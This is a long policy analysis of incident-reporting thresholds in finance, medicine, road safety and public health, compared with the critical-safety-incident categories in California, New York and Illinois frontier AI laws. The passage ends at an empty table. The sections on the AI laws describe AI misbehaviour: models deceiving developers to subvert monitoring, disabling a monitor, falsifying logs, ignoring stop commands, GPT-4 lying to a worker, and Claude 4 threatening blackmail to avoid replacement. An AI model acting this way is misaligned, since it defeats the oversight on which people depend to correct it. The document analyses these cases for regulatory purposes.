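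The health department's interim rule of 2009 required organisations to disclose a breach only if it posed a "significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to the patient. Critics objected that organisations could set that threshold much too high, and in 2013 the department replaced it with the present test, which concerns the data rather than the patient's likely injury. By contrast, the EU's proposed GDPR change would make reporting depend more on the company's estimate of harm.

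A threshold based only on the number of people affected ignores how seriously each person is harmed. A clinic that reveals the HIV status of 499 patients can wait for the annual report, while one that reveals the appointment times of 500 patients can't. This weakness has a limited effect because the threshold determines only how quickly and publicly the organisation reports, and patients hear about the incident either way.

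A similar rule for AI would need to define an affected person. Suppose a health chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 5,000 accounts, and one user in 100 takes it and is seriously injured. If lawmakers counted people exposed to the error, as HIPAA counts patients whose data leaked, the total would be about 5,000, well over the threshold. If they counted only the injured, it would be 50, just short of the "more than 50" in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The developer can count the exposed accounts from its own logs but may never learn about the injuries.

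Counting the people exposed to an incident is practical, but it ignores severity. A rule that counted everyone who received a wrong answer would treat an incorrect cooking time like an incorrect drug dose. HIPAA avoids this problem by covering only health data, which are nearly always sensitive. A similar rule for AI would need to list the subjects or uses in which a wrong answer is serious enough to count.

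### DORA's six thresholds

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to report "major" technology incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) specifies what makes an incident major. The incident must affect critical services, and the company then tests it against six thresholds.

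| Criterion | The company meets it if |
|---|---|
| Critical services (always required) | The incident affects systems behind critical or important functions, or financial services that need authorisation or supervision, or an attacker gets into the company's systems |
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients, or more than 30% of financial counterparts, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value, or any client or counterpart that is especially important to the business or the market |
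| Reputation | The media cover it, or different clients complain repeatedly, or the company probably can't meet regulatory requirements, or it will probably lose enough clients to matter |
| Duration and downtime | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or services behind critical functions are down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in two or more member states |
| Data losses | Damage to data harms the company's business objectives or regulatory compliance, or an attacker gains access that may lead to data losses |
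| Economic impact | It costs the company more than €100,000, or probably will |

An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets any two of the six thresholds, or just the one for malicious access that may lead to data losses.

Suppose a bank updates the AI model that screens card payments for fraud, and for three hours the model declines some genuine payments. The bank has 800,000 card clients, all in one country, and handles a million payments worth €40 million on an average day. The model wrongly declines 70,000 payments worth €2.8 million from 60,000 clients. The bank would classify the incident as follows:

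1. Card payments are a supervised financial service, so the incident affects critical services and the bank has to go on.
2. Nobody broke in. The bank therefore needs two thresholds.
3. The 60,000 clients are 7.5 per cent of the total and fewer than 100,000. The declined payments are 7 per cent of a normal day's payments, both by number and by value. No especially important client lost access, so the bank does not meet the client threshold.
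4. No newspaper has covered the problem, few clients have complained, and the bank expects neither regulatory trouble nor lost business. It does not meet the reputation threshold.
5. The service was partly unavailable for three hours, and partial unavailability counts as downtime. The bank meets the two-hour threshold.
6. The effects stayed in one country, and the bank did not lose, alter or leak any data. Neither of those thresholds is met.
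7. Overtime cost €20,000, compensation €50,000 and lost fees €10,000. The total of €80,000 is below €100,000.

The bank meets one threshold, so the incident is not major. If a local newspaper then runs a story about people stranded at supermarket tills, the bank meets the reputation threshold as well and has to report, although no client is worse off than before. It would also have to report if it paid clients another €30,000 in compensation, so a bank can avoid reporting by refusing to compensate its clients.

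DORA is only partly a test of harm to others. Its economic threshold counts only the company's costs, so a client's loss enters the sum only if the company compensates for it. Downtime of three hours and costs of €110,000 make an incident major even if it affects few clients. If 150,000 clients can't pay for an hour and a half, but the bank meets no other threshold, the incident is not major. (DORA also has a rule for combining recurring incidents that have the same cause.)

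The 10 per cent threshold is the lower of the two for companies with fewer than a million clients, and above that size the 100,000 threshold is lower. The Commission explains that it added the absolute number mainly for larger companies. An AI assistant with 500 million users would reach 100,000 when an incident affected 0.02 per cent of them, while 10 per cent would be 50 million people.

Gomez and colleagues present DORA as a middle way between the AI Act's open wording and California's very high thresholds. They give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both California's 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds. They call DORA's criteria measurable and "calibrated to operational realities". That description is fair for banks, though many respondents to the public consultation on the draft criteria thought the method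 too complex and worried about having to report while still responding to the incident.

The same numbers would work badly for a global AI developer. Almost any incident involving a product used across Europe affects two member states, and a large developer could easily spend €100,000 on lawyers and staff time in response. Those two thresholds alone would classify nearly every incident that affected critical services as major. Lawmakers would have to raise the cost threshold, drop the geographical one or require a third.

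They would also need substitutes for DORA's measures of disruption. Duration and downtime are reasonable proxies for harm when a service stops, but poor ones when an AI system runs smoothly and wrongly refuses 60,000 people a loan. Useful substitutes might include the number of people who received a seriously wrong decision and the share of those decisions that the company can still reverse. "Critical services" would have to mean uses such as diagnosis, lending or welfare payments, but a developer often doesn't know what its customers use a model for.

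DORA's rule for combining thresholds would transfer to AI incidents better than its specific numbers. Under this rule, several moderate effects together count as one major incident. The severity scale that Gomez and colleagues tried could not do this for deepfakes and psychological harm.

### China's grades

China's cybersecurity-incident reporting rules, in force since 1 November 2025, leave companies the least judgement on the criteria that have numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, sorts incidents into four grades. Companies must report those in the top three, and a higher grade means that the news travels faster up the government. One criterion is enough to place an incident in a grade. Three of the criteria concern ordinary people fairly directly:

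| Grade | People whose personal data leak | People whose water, power, heating or transport suffers | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 100 million or more | 10 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |
| Major | 10 million or more | 1 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
| Relatively major | 1 million or more | 100,000 or more | 5 million yuan or more |

Other criteria depend on national security and social stability, where the wording is much vaguer.

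China's thresholds for leaked data are very high by Western standards. If an AI note-taking tool exposed the medical records of 600 patients, a European hospital would almost certainly have to tell its regulator, and an American one would appear on the public list. A Chinese hospital would be far below the million-person threshold, but it might still have to report the leak under China's separate personal-information law, which sets no minimum number of people.

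The economic figures are low compared with those in the American AI laws. Five million yuan is about $700,000. The $25.6 million scam, roughly 180 million yuan, would be large enough for the top grade, but it probably wouldn't count as a cybersecurity incident in China because the incident has to harm a network, an information system or the data and applications in it. The definition includes software defects as a cause, so an AI failure that cut off a city's heating would fit it more easily than it would fit a rule limited to attacks.

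Some of the criteria measure the spread of illegal content on websites that attackers have altered. The thresholds for the top grade include 100,000 reposts or a million views. An AI company or platform could often count these. If a million people read a false evacuation order written by a model, the company would know within hours, long before anyone could say how many people had fled or been hurt. But views do not measure harm, since readers may ignore the order. A rule for AI would therefore need to specify which kinds of content are dangerous enough to require a report based on reach alone.

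## Lists of reportable events in medicine, road safety and public health

With thresholds like China's, a company has to measure the harm before it knows whether to report. A list of reportable events avoids most of that work. The regulator names the types of event that count, such as a death or an air bag deployment, and the company reports each one without judging how important it is. US rules on medical devices and automated cars use such lists, as do the international rules on disease outbreaks.

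### Medical devices

Companies that make medical devices for the US market report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal health regulator. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations, a maker has to report when it learns that one of its devices:

- may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or
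- has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

The maker normally has 30 calendar days to report an event, but only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) defines an injury as serious if it threatens someone's life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The device may have contributed through a fault, a poor design, a misleading label or a mistake by the person using it.

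Suppose a hospital calculates insulin doses with AI software that the FDA regulates as a medical device. Whether the maker has to report depends on what happens:

1. The software recommends ten times the right dose, and the patient nearly dies but recovers fully in two days. The maker has to report, because a life-threatening injury is serious even if the danger passes.
2. The software makes the same error, but a nurse notices and gives the right dose. The maker still has to report, because a tenfold overdose would be likely to kill or seriously injure the next patient.
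3. The software works as designed, but the screen does not show the unit of weight. A nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms and the patient is seriously injured. The maker has to report.
4. The screen is clear, and the nurse simply mistypes the weight and corrects it before anyone is hurt. The maker does not have to report, but it should keep a record.

If a medical device injured 200 people by recommending a harmful insulin dose, its maker would have to report every injury, whatever its revenue. Even a single injured patient would require a report. But the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that recommended the same dose would normally be exempt, because US law treats a product as a medical device mainly when its maker intends it for medical use.

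The device rules still require a manufacturer to judge whether an injury is serious and, when nobody was hurt, whether the malfunction would be likely to hurt someone if it happened again. Court rulings can limit this discretion. In a 2009 case involving the manufacturer TMJ Implants, a federal appeals court agreed that consequences that look clinically insignificant are serious injuries if they lead to treatment such as antibiotics or further surgery.

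The maker also has to investigate each event, look for missing facts and explain any it could not find. Hospitals must report serious injuries to the maker, and deaths to both the maker and the FDA, so the FDA can compare two accounts of the same death. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* describes these reports as only one of several sources the agency needs, and the agency never learns of many injuries.

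### Crashes involving automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its Standing General Order therefore already applies to AI systems that injure bystanders, but Wei and Heim note that such single-industry rules do not generally cover general-purpose AI. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and binds only the companies that NHTSA has named in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

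The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving under at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which control steering and speed while a human driver watches the road.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an air bag opens, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
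| A vehicle has to be towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

Companies can apply most of these triggers without assessing the harm. A crash is serious enough to report if an ambulance takes someone to hospital or an air bag opens in any vehicle involved.

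The link between the AI system and the harm is just as mechanical, since the system only has to have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. In August 2026 a Waymo robotaxi was among the vehicles in a Dallas accident that killed a pedestrian. It did not appear to be at fault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but the duty to report applies regardless of fault. The 30-second window also means that a company can't avoid a report just because its software handed control back to the driver right before the impact.

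A robotaxi company may have to report a crash even if its car touched no one. For example, if a robotaxi brakes sharply and the van behind it swerves into a cyclist, the company has to report the crash as soon as it hears an allegation that the braking contributed, whether or not it has checked the facts. The allegation can come from a customer, a newspaper or a lawsuit. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency defined a crash broadly and objectively to limit companies' "subjective judgment calls".

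The June 2025 amendment dropped a one-day deadline for some reports, and companies no longer have to file monthly when they have nothing to report. Usually only one company now has to report each crash. The amendment also added the $1,000 threshold, which excludes many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA concluded from thousands of reports that such minor collisions rarely revealed a defect.

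In May 2026 NHTSA considered fourteen public comments and decided to keep the order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a regulation. According to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026), a federal strategy published in September promises that crash-reporting oversight will continue. If NHTSA does nothing more, the reporting duty will lapse in April 2028, three years after the agency issued the current version.

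NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year. Of these, 3,704 would be first reports on Level 2 systems, 5,425 would be first reports on automated driving systems, and the rest would be updates. The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, roughly ten full-time jobs across the industry.

Most reports on robotaxis concern minor collisions. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of them. In 43 available reports, Tesla's robotaxis had a median speed of 1 mph before the crash, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the news site Electrek.

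Waymo also put many more cars on the road, so the rise in Los Angeles doesn't show that its cars became more dangerous. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a maker of Level 2 cars may never hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch, while a company whose cars transmit data learns of it almost at once. The second company may report more crashes only because it knows about more of them.

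The order also does not cover dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the order did not require Waymo to report any of these incidents.

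NHTSA also warned developers in July that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and driven into active emergency scenes, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Delaying an ambulance could lead to a death, but the order requires a company to report the incident only if its robotaxi hits something or contributes to someone else's collision. NHTSA has refused to add near misses to the list because reporting them would increase the burden on companies.

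### The Cruise case

A crash can meet the reporting triggers and still be described to the regulator in a misleading way. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The driver who had hit her first fled.

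The crash clearly met NHTSA's triggers, since a car had struck a pedestrian who needed hospital treatment. Cruise reported it promptly, but its first written reports to NHTSA described the collision and left out the dragging, which Cruise already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew before the company's meetings with regulators the next day.

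At those meetings Cruise relied on a video and did not describe the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had interrupted some of the showings. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and described managers preoccupied with correcting news reports that Cruise's car had hit the woman first.

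The penalties came from several authorities:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise in September 2024. Cruise paid $1.5 million and accepted extra reporting requirements.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case.

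These payments total about $2.1 million. NHTSA's share was about 1 per cent of the $139.4 million maximum that it can now impose for a related series of violations. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later after investing billions of dollars in it.

The list worked as a trigger, because NHTSA knew about the crash within a day or so. But no list included what the car did after the collision, which was the most important fact for safety. The obvious place for it on the current form is the free-text narrative, one of only three items that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Tesla has requested this for four recent Cybercab crashes, and Electrek could not tell from the public data who was at fault in them.

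Some commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to require independent verification of reports. NHTSA declined because checking would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. It relies instead on police reports, news coverage, complaints and its own investigations. A company must update a report when it receives materially new information but, unlike a device maker, does not have to look for more. The device rule would not have prevented Cruise's omission, since Cruise already had the information. It would have more effect on a developer that knows a model was involved in an accident and would prefer not to know the details.

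### Disease outbreaks

In 2003 the international rules on disease reporting covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under those rules to report SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease that had appeared in the south of the country a few months earlier.

Countries replaced the rules in 2005 with a new version of the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. The duty falls on governments, not companies. Annex 2 of the regulations sorts events into three groups:

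- One case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS is enough. The country must always notify the WHO.
- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and certain other diseases are familiar in some places and alarming in others. The country must always assess an outbreak with four questions.
- Any other event that could be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause, goes through the same four questions.

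A country has to notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment of an event if at least two of the following are true: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk of international spread, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

A country must notify the WHO of a dozen cases of severe pneumonia that doctors can't explain, because the effect is serious and the event is unusual, even if nobody knows yet whether the disease spreads between people. An ordinary winter flu season may kill far more people, but the country has no duty to report it. The season meets only the seriousness criterion, because it is expected, the virus is already everywhere, and no country will close its borders over it. A contaminated batch of exported baby food that has made a few infants mildly ill could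 require notification, because the event is unusual and the product may already be in other countries.

A government that finds one case of a disease in the always-notify group, such as smallpox, must notify the WHO even if it reasonably thinks the outbreak is under control. This removes the temptation to wait for more cases. Gomez and colleagues use the group as a model for AI events that companies would have to escalate before any harm occurs.

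### How lists compare with judgement tests

The main advantage of a list is that companies and regulators can predict which events must be reported. Under investor materiality, Navient and SR Bancorp could classify similar data losses differently, and both may have had defensible reasons. If a list includes crashes that put a cyclist in hospital, a robotaxi company that doesn't report one has broken the rule, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the company's opinion was unreasonable.

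This advantage shrinks as the items on the list get vaguer. There is almost no room to dispute whether an air bag deployed, but deciding whether a malfunction is "likely to" cause serious injury requires a forecast. In the state AI laws, the catastrophic-risk item contains a threshold of its own.

Companies can game both judgement tests and lists. A company can avoid a report under a judgement test by taking a more optimistic view of the same facts, but under a list it has to change the facts or how it describes them. A robotaxi company could drive a damaged car back to the depot instead of calling a tow truck, or estimate the damage at $950 to stay under the reporting threshold. It has much less influence over whether paramedics take a pedestrian to hospital, so triggers that depend on outsiders are harder to manipulate.

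The categories are another weak point. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes classified automated driving systems as Level 2 systems, which carry a lighter reporting duty, and Level 2 systems as automated driving systems. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes that Electrek found appear in the Level 2 data, because a test driver was present and the driver-assistance system was on. That may well be the correct category, but minor damage in similar tests would then not be reportable.

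Lists work worst for new kinds of harm. Cars hurt people in fairly few ways, mostly in collisions, yet NHTSA's list still missed the school buses and the ambulances. People use general-purpose AI for medicine, programming, banking and companionship, and it may hurt them differently in each. Judgement tests handle this variety better than lists do.

A list for AI would need some way to cover unforeseen events, and existing regimes do this differently. The medical device rule covers malfunctions without listing specific faults, so a maker must report a dangerous new fault even before it injures anybody. This depends on knowing what counts as a malfunction, which is easier for an insulin calculator with a specification than for a chatbot that is supposed to discuss anything.

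NHTSA's order has no catch-all category, but car makers have a separate legal duty to report safety defects, and the agency can investigate problems the order doesn't cover. It can also change the list of reportable crashes, and it amended the order three times between 2021 and 2025. Changes will probably take longer once the order becomes a regulation, because agencies usually have to propose a rule and consider comments before adopting it.

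The WHO's approach is the most explicit. It combines a short list that allows no discretion with a test that covers everything else. Lawmakers could adapt the test for AI with these questions:

- Is the harm serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could the same fault or misuse affect other people?
- Would other companies or authorities need to act?

Two yes answers would require a report. The incident in which an AI system deleted a company's code would qualify, because losing all of it is serious and the same fault could affect other customers. The $25.6 million scam would also qualify if the developer knew about it, because the loss was serious and criminals could repeat the method. A chatbot giving one user a wrong train time would not. Thousands of companies would probably interpret "serious" and "unusual" differently, so this test would be less predictable than the list beside it.

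A catch-all also brings back the problem that companies have a motive to keep quiet. In late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, the kind of event the four questions are meant to cover. The WHO learned of the outbreak from a statement on the city health commission's website and then had to ask the Chinese authorities for information.

The WHO can use unofficial sources and ask a country to verify what it finds. NHTSA also has outside evidence, since a car crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report. A harmful conversation with a chatbot may leave a record only in the developer's logs and on the user's phone. A regulator receiving AI incident reports will therefore have less outside evidence to help it detect when a company has misapplied a catch-all, or has left out the worst part of an event, as Cruise did.

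## Critical safety incidents under California, New York and Illinois law

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share four categories of reportable event, with no catch-all for other events, however serious or unusual. The categories come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word, so their laws share any gaps in California's list.

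| Category | What has to happen | What has to result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, materialises | Harm, normally to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property |
| Loss of control | A frontier model is out of control | Death or bodily injury |
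| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Stolen weights and lost control

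In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Suppose a developer discovers that thieves have copied its model's weights. It does not have to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. If someone later buys the copy and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the theft becomes reportable once the developer learns of the connection. If the buyer instead uses the copy to steal $900 million, the developer still does not have to report the theft.

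An injury as small as a broken finger is probably enough, because the definition of a critical safety incident uses the term "bodily injury," while the definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury."

A developer's duty to report can depend on whether someone tampered with the model. If a saboteur alters a model's weights so that it recommends ten times the right dose of insulin, and one patient falls ill, the developer has to report. If the model gives the same advice to 200 patients because of poor training, the developer almost certainly does not have to. The EU's NIS2 directive has a similar quirk.

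The loss-of-control category has the lowest bar for harm and the vaguest trigger, because none of the three laws defines "loss of control". The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", but the loss-of-control category does not specify whose control matters. If an AI agent running a factory robot ignored the operator's command to stop and broke a worker's arm, the operator would have lost control, but the developer could still cut off the agent's access to the model. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that only its own control counts.

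Property damage is not enough here either. The AI system that deleted all of a company's code may well have been out of control, but nobody was injured, so its developer would not have to report the incident in this category.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes, which include reducing some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". The analysis doesn't identify the categories, but they are probably weight theft and loss of control, because both now require death or injury. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

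A reasonable argument for the change is that unauthorised access to weights includes an employee opening a file without permission, and a state office gains little from hearing about that. But the same committee analysis describes the purpose of reporting as dealing with harms before they escalate into catastrophes, and requiring injury works against that purpose when weights are stolen. The authorities can do most in the first days, when they might still trace the copies or warn hosting companies, but the developer has no duty to tell them then. Lawmakers could have excluded the trivial cases by limiting the category to weights that leave the company.

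### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". It is a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its release of the model, will materially contribute to harm past either the casualty figure or the dollar figure. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
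- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count toward one threshold, and property damage counts toward a separate one. A cyberattack that an AI carried out without human supervision, killing 40 people and destroying $900 million of property, would therefore meet neither.

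The list of conduct probably excludes more incidents than the figures do. If the hypothetical AI product seriously injured the 200 people by giving bad medical advice, none of the three kinds of conduct would fit. The incident would involve no weapon, and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. Murder and assault generally require a guilty state of mind, and a human adviser who made an honest mistake would be guilty of neither. The list also omits arson and kidnapping, so if an unsupervised model started a fire that injured 60 people, the developer would have to consider whether the fire amounted to assault or a cyberattack.

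"Single incident" also has no definition. If one faulty software update leads to 200 separate injuries over a month, a developer could count one incident or 200. The phrase generally excludes harm that builds up through many unconnected events.

The wording of the catastrophic-harm category raises two more problems. First, developers must report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a group uses expert-level help from a model to release a nerve agent in a railway station, hoping to kill hundreds, and 12 people die. On the natural reading, the developer does not have to report this under the catastrophic-harm category, because the death toll did not pass 50. But one could argue that the risk of mass death was real and that part of it materialised. Second, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable". If a model caused a disaster that nobody could have predicted,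 a developer might claim that no catastrophic risk had existed to materialise. A California court would probably resist that argument, because the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than another AI model of this type. If a chemistry textbook contains the same recipe, the model's version is excluded. The committee's analysis relates the definition to the idea of marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what search engines and other older technologies already made possible.
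- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** If the armed forces lawfully use a frontier model in an operation that kills 60 people, the developer has no catastrophic risk to report.
- **Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it.

These exclusions are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they affect the catastrophic-harm and deception categories but not weight theft or loss of control. Under the wording, a developer must still report an incident in which a model used by the army goes out of control and injures a soldier. However, California's Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might remove the duty to report.

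### Lost share value

Under section 22757.16 of the California law, a loss in the value of equity (ownership stakes in companies, mainly shares) is not damage to or loss of property, so it does not count toward the $1 billion figure.

Suppose a frontier model acting without supervision breaks into a listed retailer's computers and destroys its inventory records. The retailer spends $60 million restoring them, and its shares lose $3 billion in value. Under section 22757.16, the lost share value doesn't count toward the reporting threshold, so only the $60 million and any other property damage do. Without that section, the developer would have had to report the attack because of the fall in share value.

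The exclusion covers losses on the retailer's shares as well as the developer's, even though the retailer's shareholders are third parties and may include pension savers with no connection to AI. There are good reasons for this. A share price falls partly because investors expect the company to pay for repairs, so counting both the fall and the repairs would count some of the damage twice. Prices also move for unrelated reasons and can recover within days. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 billion is a move of 0.1 per cent, which may happen several times in an hour.

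The exclusion covers only a loss of value. If a model stole $1.2 billion worth of shares from people's brokerage accounts, that should count, because the owners would have lost the shares themselves and the Act defines property as "tangible or intangible".

The result is almost the reverse of investor materiality, which depends entirely on the effect on investors. A developer with listed shares would have to check both tests after a serious incident, and the answers could easily differ. The attack on the retailer might be material to the developer's investors if many customers left, even though the developer would not have to report it to the state.

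The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exclusion as another change made in response to opposition. New York also adopted it, in section 1423 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, as did Illinois, in the part of its Act on penalties. New York's first version, passed in 2025, had no such exclusion and counted "damages to rights in money or property", which a court might have read to include the value of shares.

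### Deception of the developer

The deception category needs no injury or damage, but it has several other conditions, and a model's behaviour has to meet all of them.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Openly refusing an instruction doesn't qualify, and neither does lying to a customer or to a company that has built an app on the model. The purpose must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding model that falsely claims to have tested its work has deceived someone, but has probably not subverted any control.

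The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, developers that tested most thoroughly for deception would have the most to report, which would discourage testing. But if a model secretly disables a monitoring program during a test of how well it writes software, the behaviour could be reportable, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

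The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave several examples of models evading human oversight, most of which would not meet these conditions. During testing, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have impaired vision, but this deceived the worker rather than the model's developer. In another test, researchers told Claude 4 that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. That was more a threat than a deception, and the researchers had built the scenario to see what the model would do.

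Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is the hardest to apply because the laws give no baseline for the increase. Suppose an AI agent working inside its developer's company edits its own activity log to hide a forbidden download. The developer itself has to decide, using logs that only it can see, whether this materially increases the chance of a catastrophe on the scale that the law defines. One safety team might conclude that a model that falsifies logs could also do so when the stakes were much higher, while another might call it a shortcut on a coding task.

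### Two definitions in one California law

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, once in the chapter that creates the reporting duty and once in the chapter of California's Labor Code that protects whistleblowers. The Labor Code definition is wider in two ways. Its weight-theft category includes damage to or loss of property as well as death and bodily injury, and it refers to "foundation models" (broadly trained general-purpose models) generally, with no minimum computing power.

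The wider definition does not require companies to report anything more. The whistleblower chapter uses the term "critical safety incident" only to determine which employees it covers, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. These would include an engineer whose job is to stop thieves from taking a model's weights and using them for fraud.

Suppose an engineer learns that someone has stolen her company's model weights, but nobody has been hurt yet. The company has no duty to report the theft. But if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, she can tell the state's Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for it.

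Some commentary mixes up the various texts. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists "loss of property" among the outcomes that make a loss of control reportable in California, but neither of California's definitions includes it there. The comparison also describes the weight-theft category in terms of foundation models, which is the whistleblower chapter's wording, and says New York's amended law requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase the amendment removed. A developer relying on this comparison might report an escaped model that had only wiped a customer's database, which California doesn't require, but the more likely harm is that people will think the law is broader than it is.

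### New York's first version

"Demonstrable evidence" comes from the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that state legislators passed in June 2025. It used the term "safety incident" and was much better suited to near misses. A developer would have had to report any known case of "critical harm". It would also have had to report four kinds of event if they occurred in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

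- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a weapon of mass destruction or a crime committed by a model without meaningful human intervention. The crime could be any offence in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which is far broader than California's short list. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. An earlier State Senate draft was broader still, covering models that acted with only "limited human intervention".

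Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She had reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Her compromise with Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, replaced much of the text with California's but kept some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline.

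The table applies both versions to some invented events.

| Event | New York's 2025 text | New York's law from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
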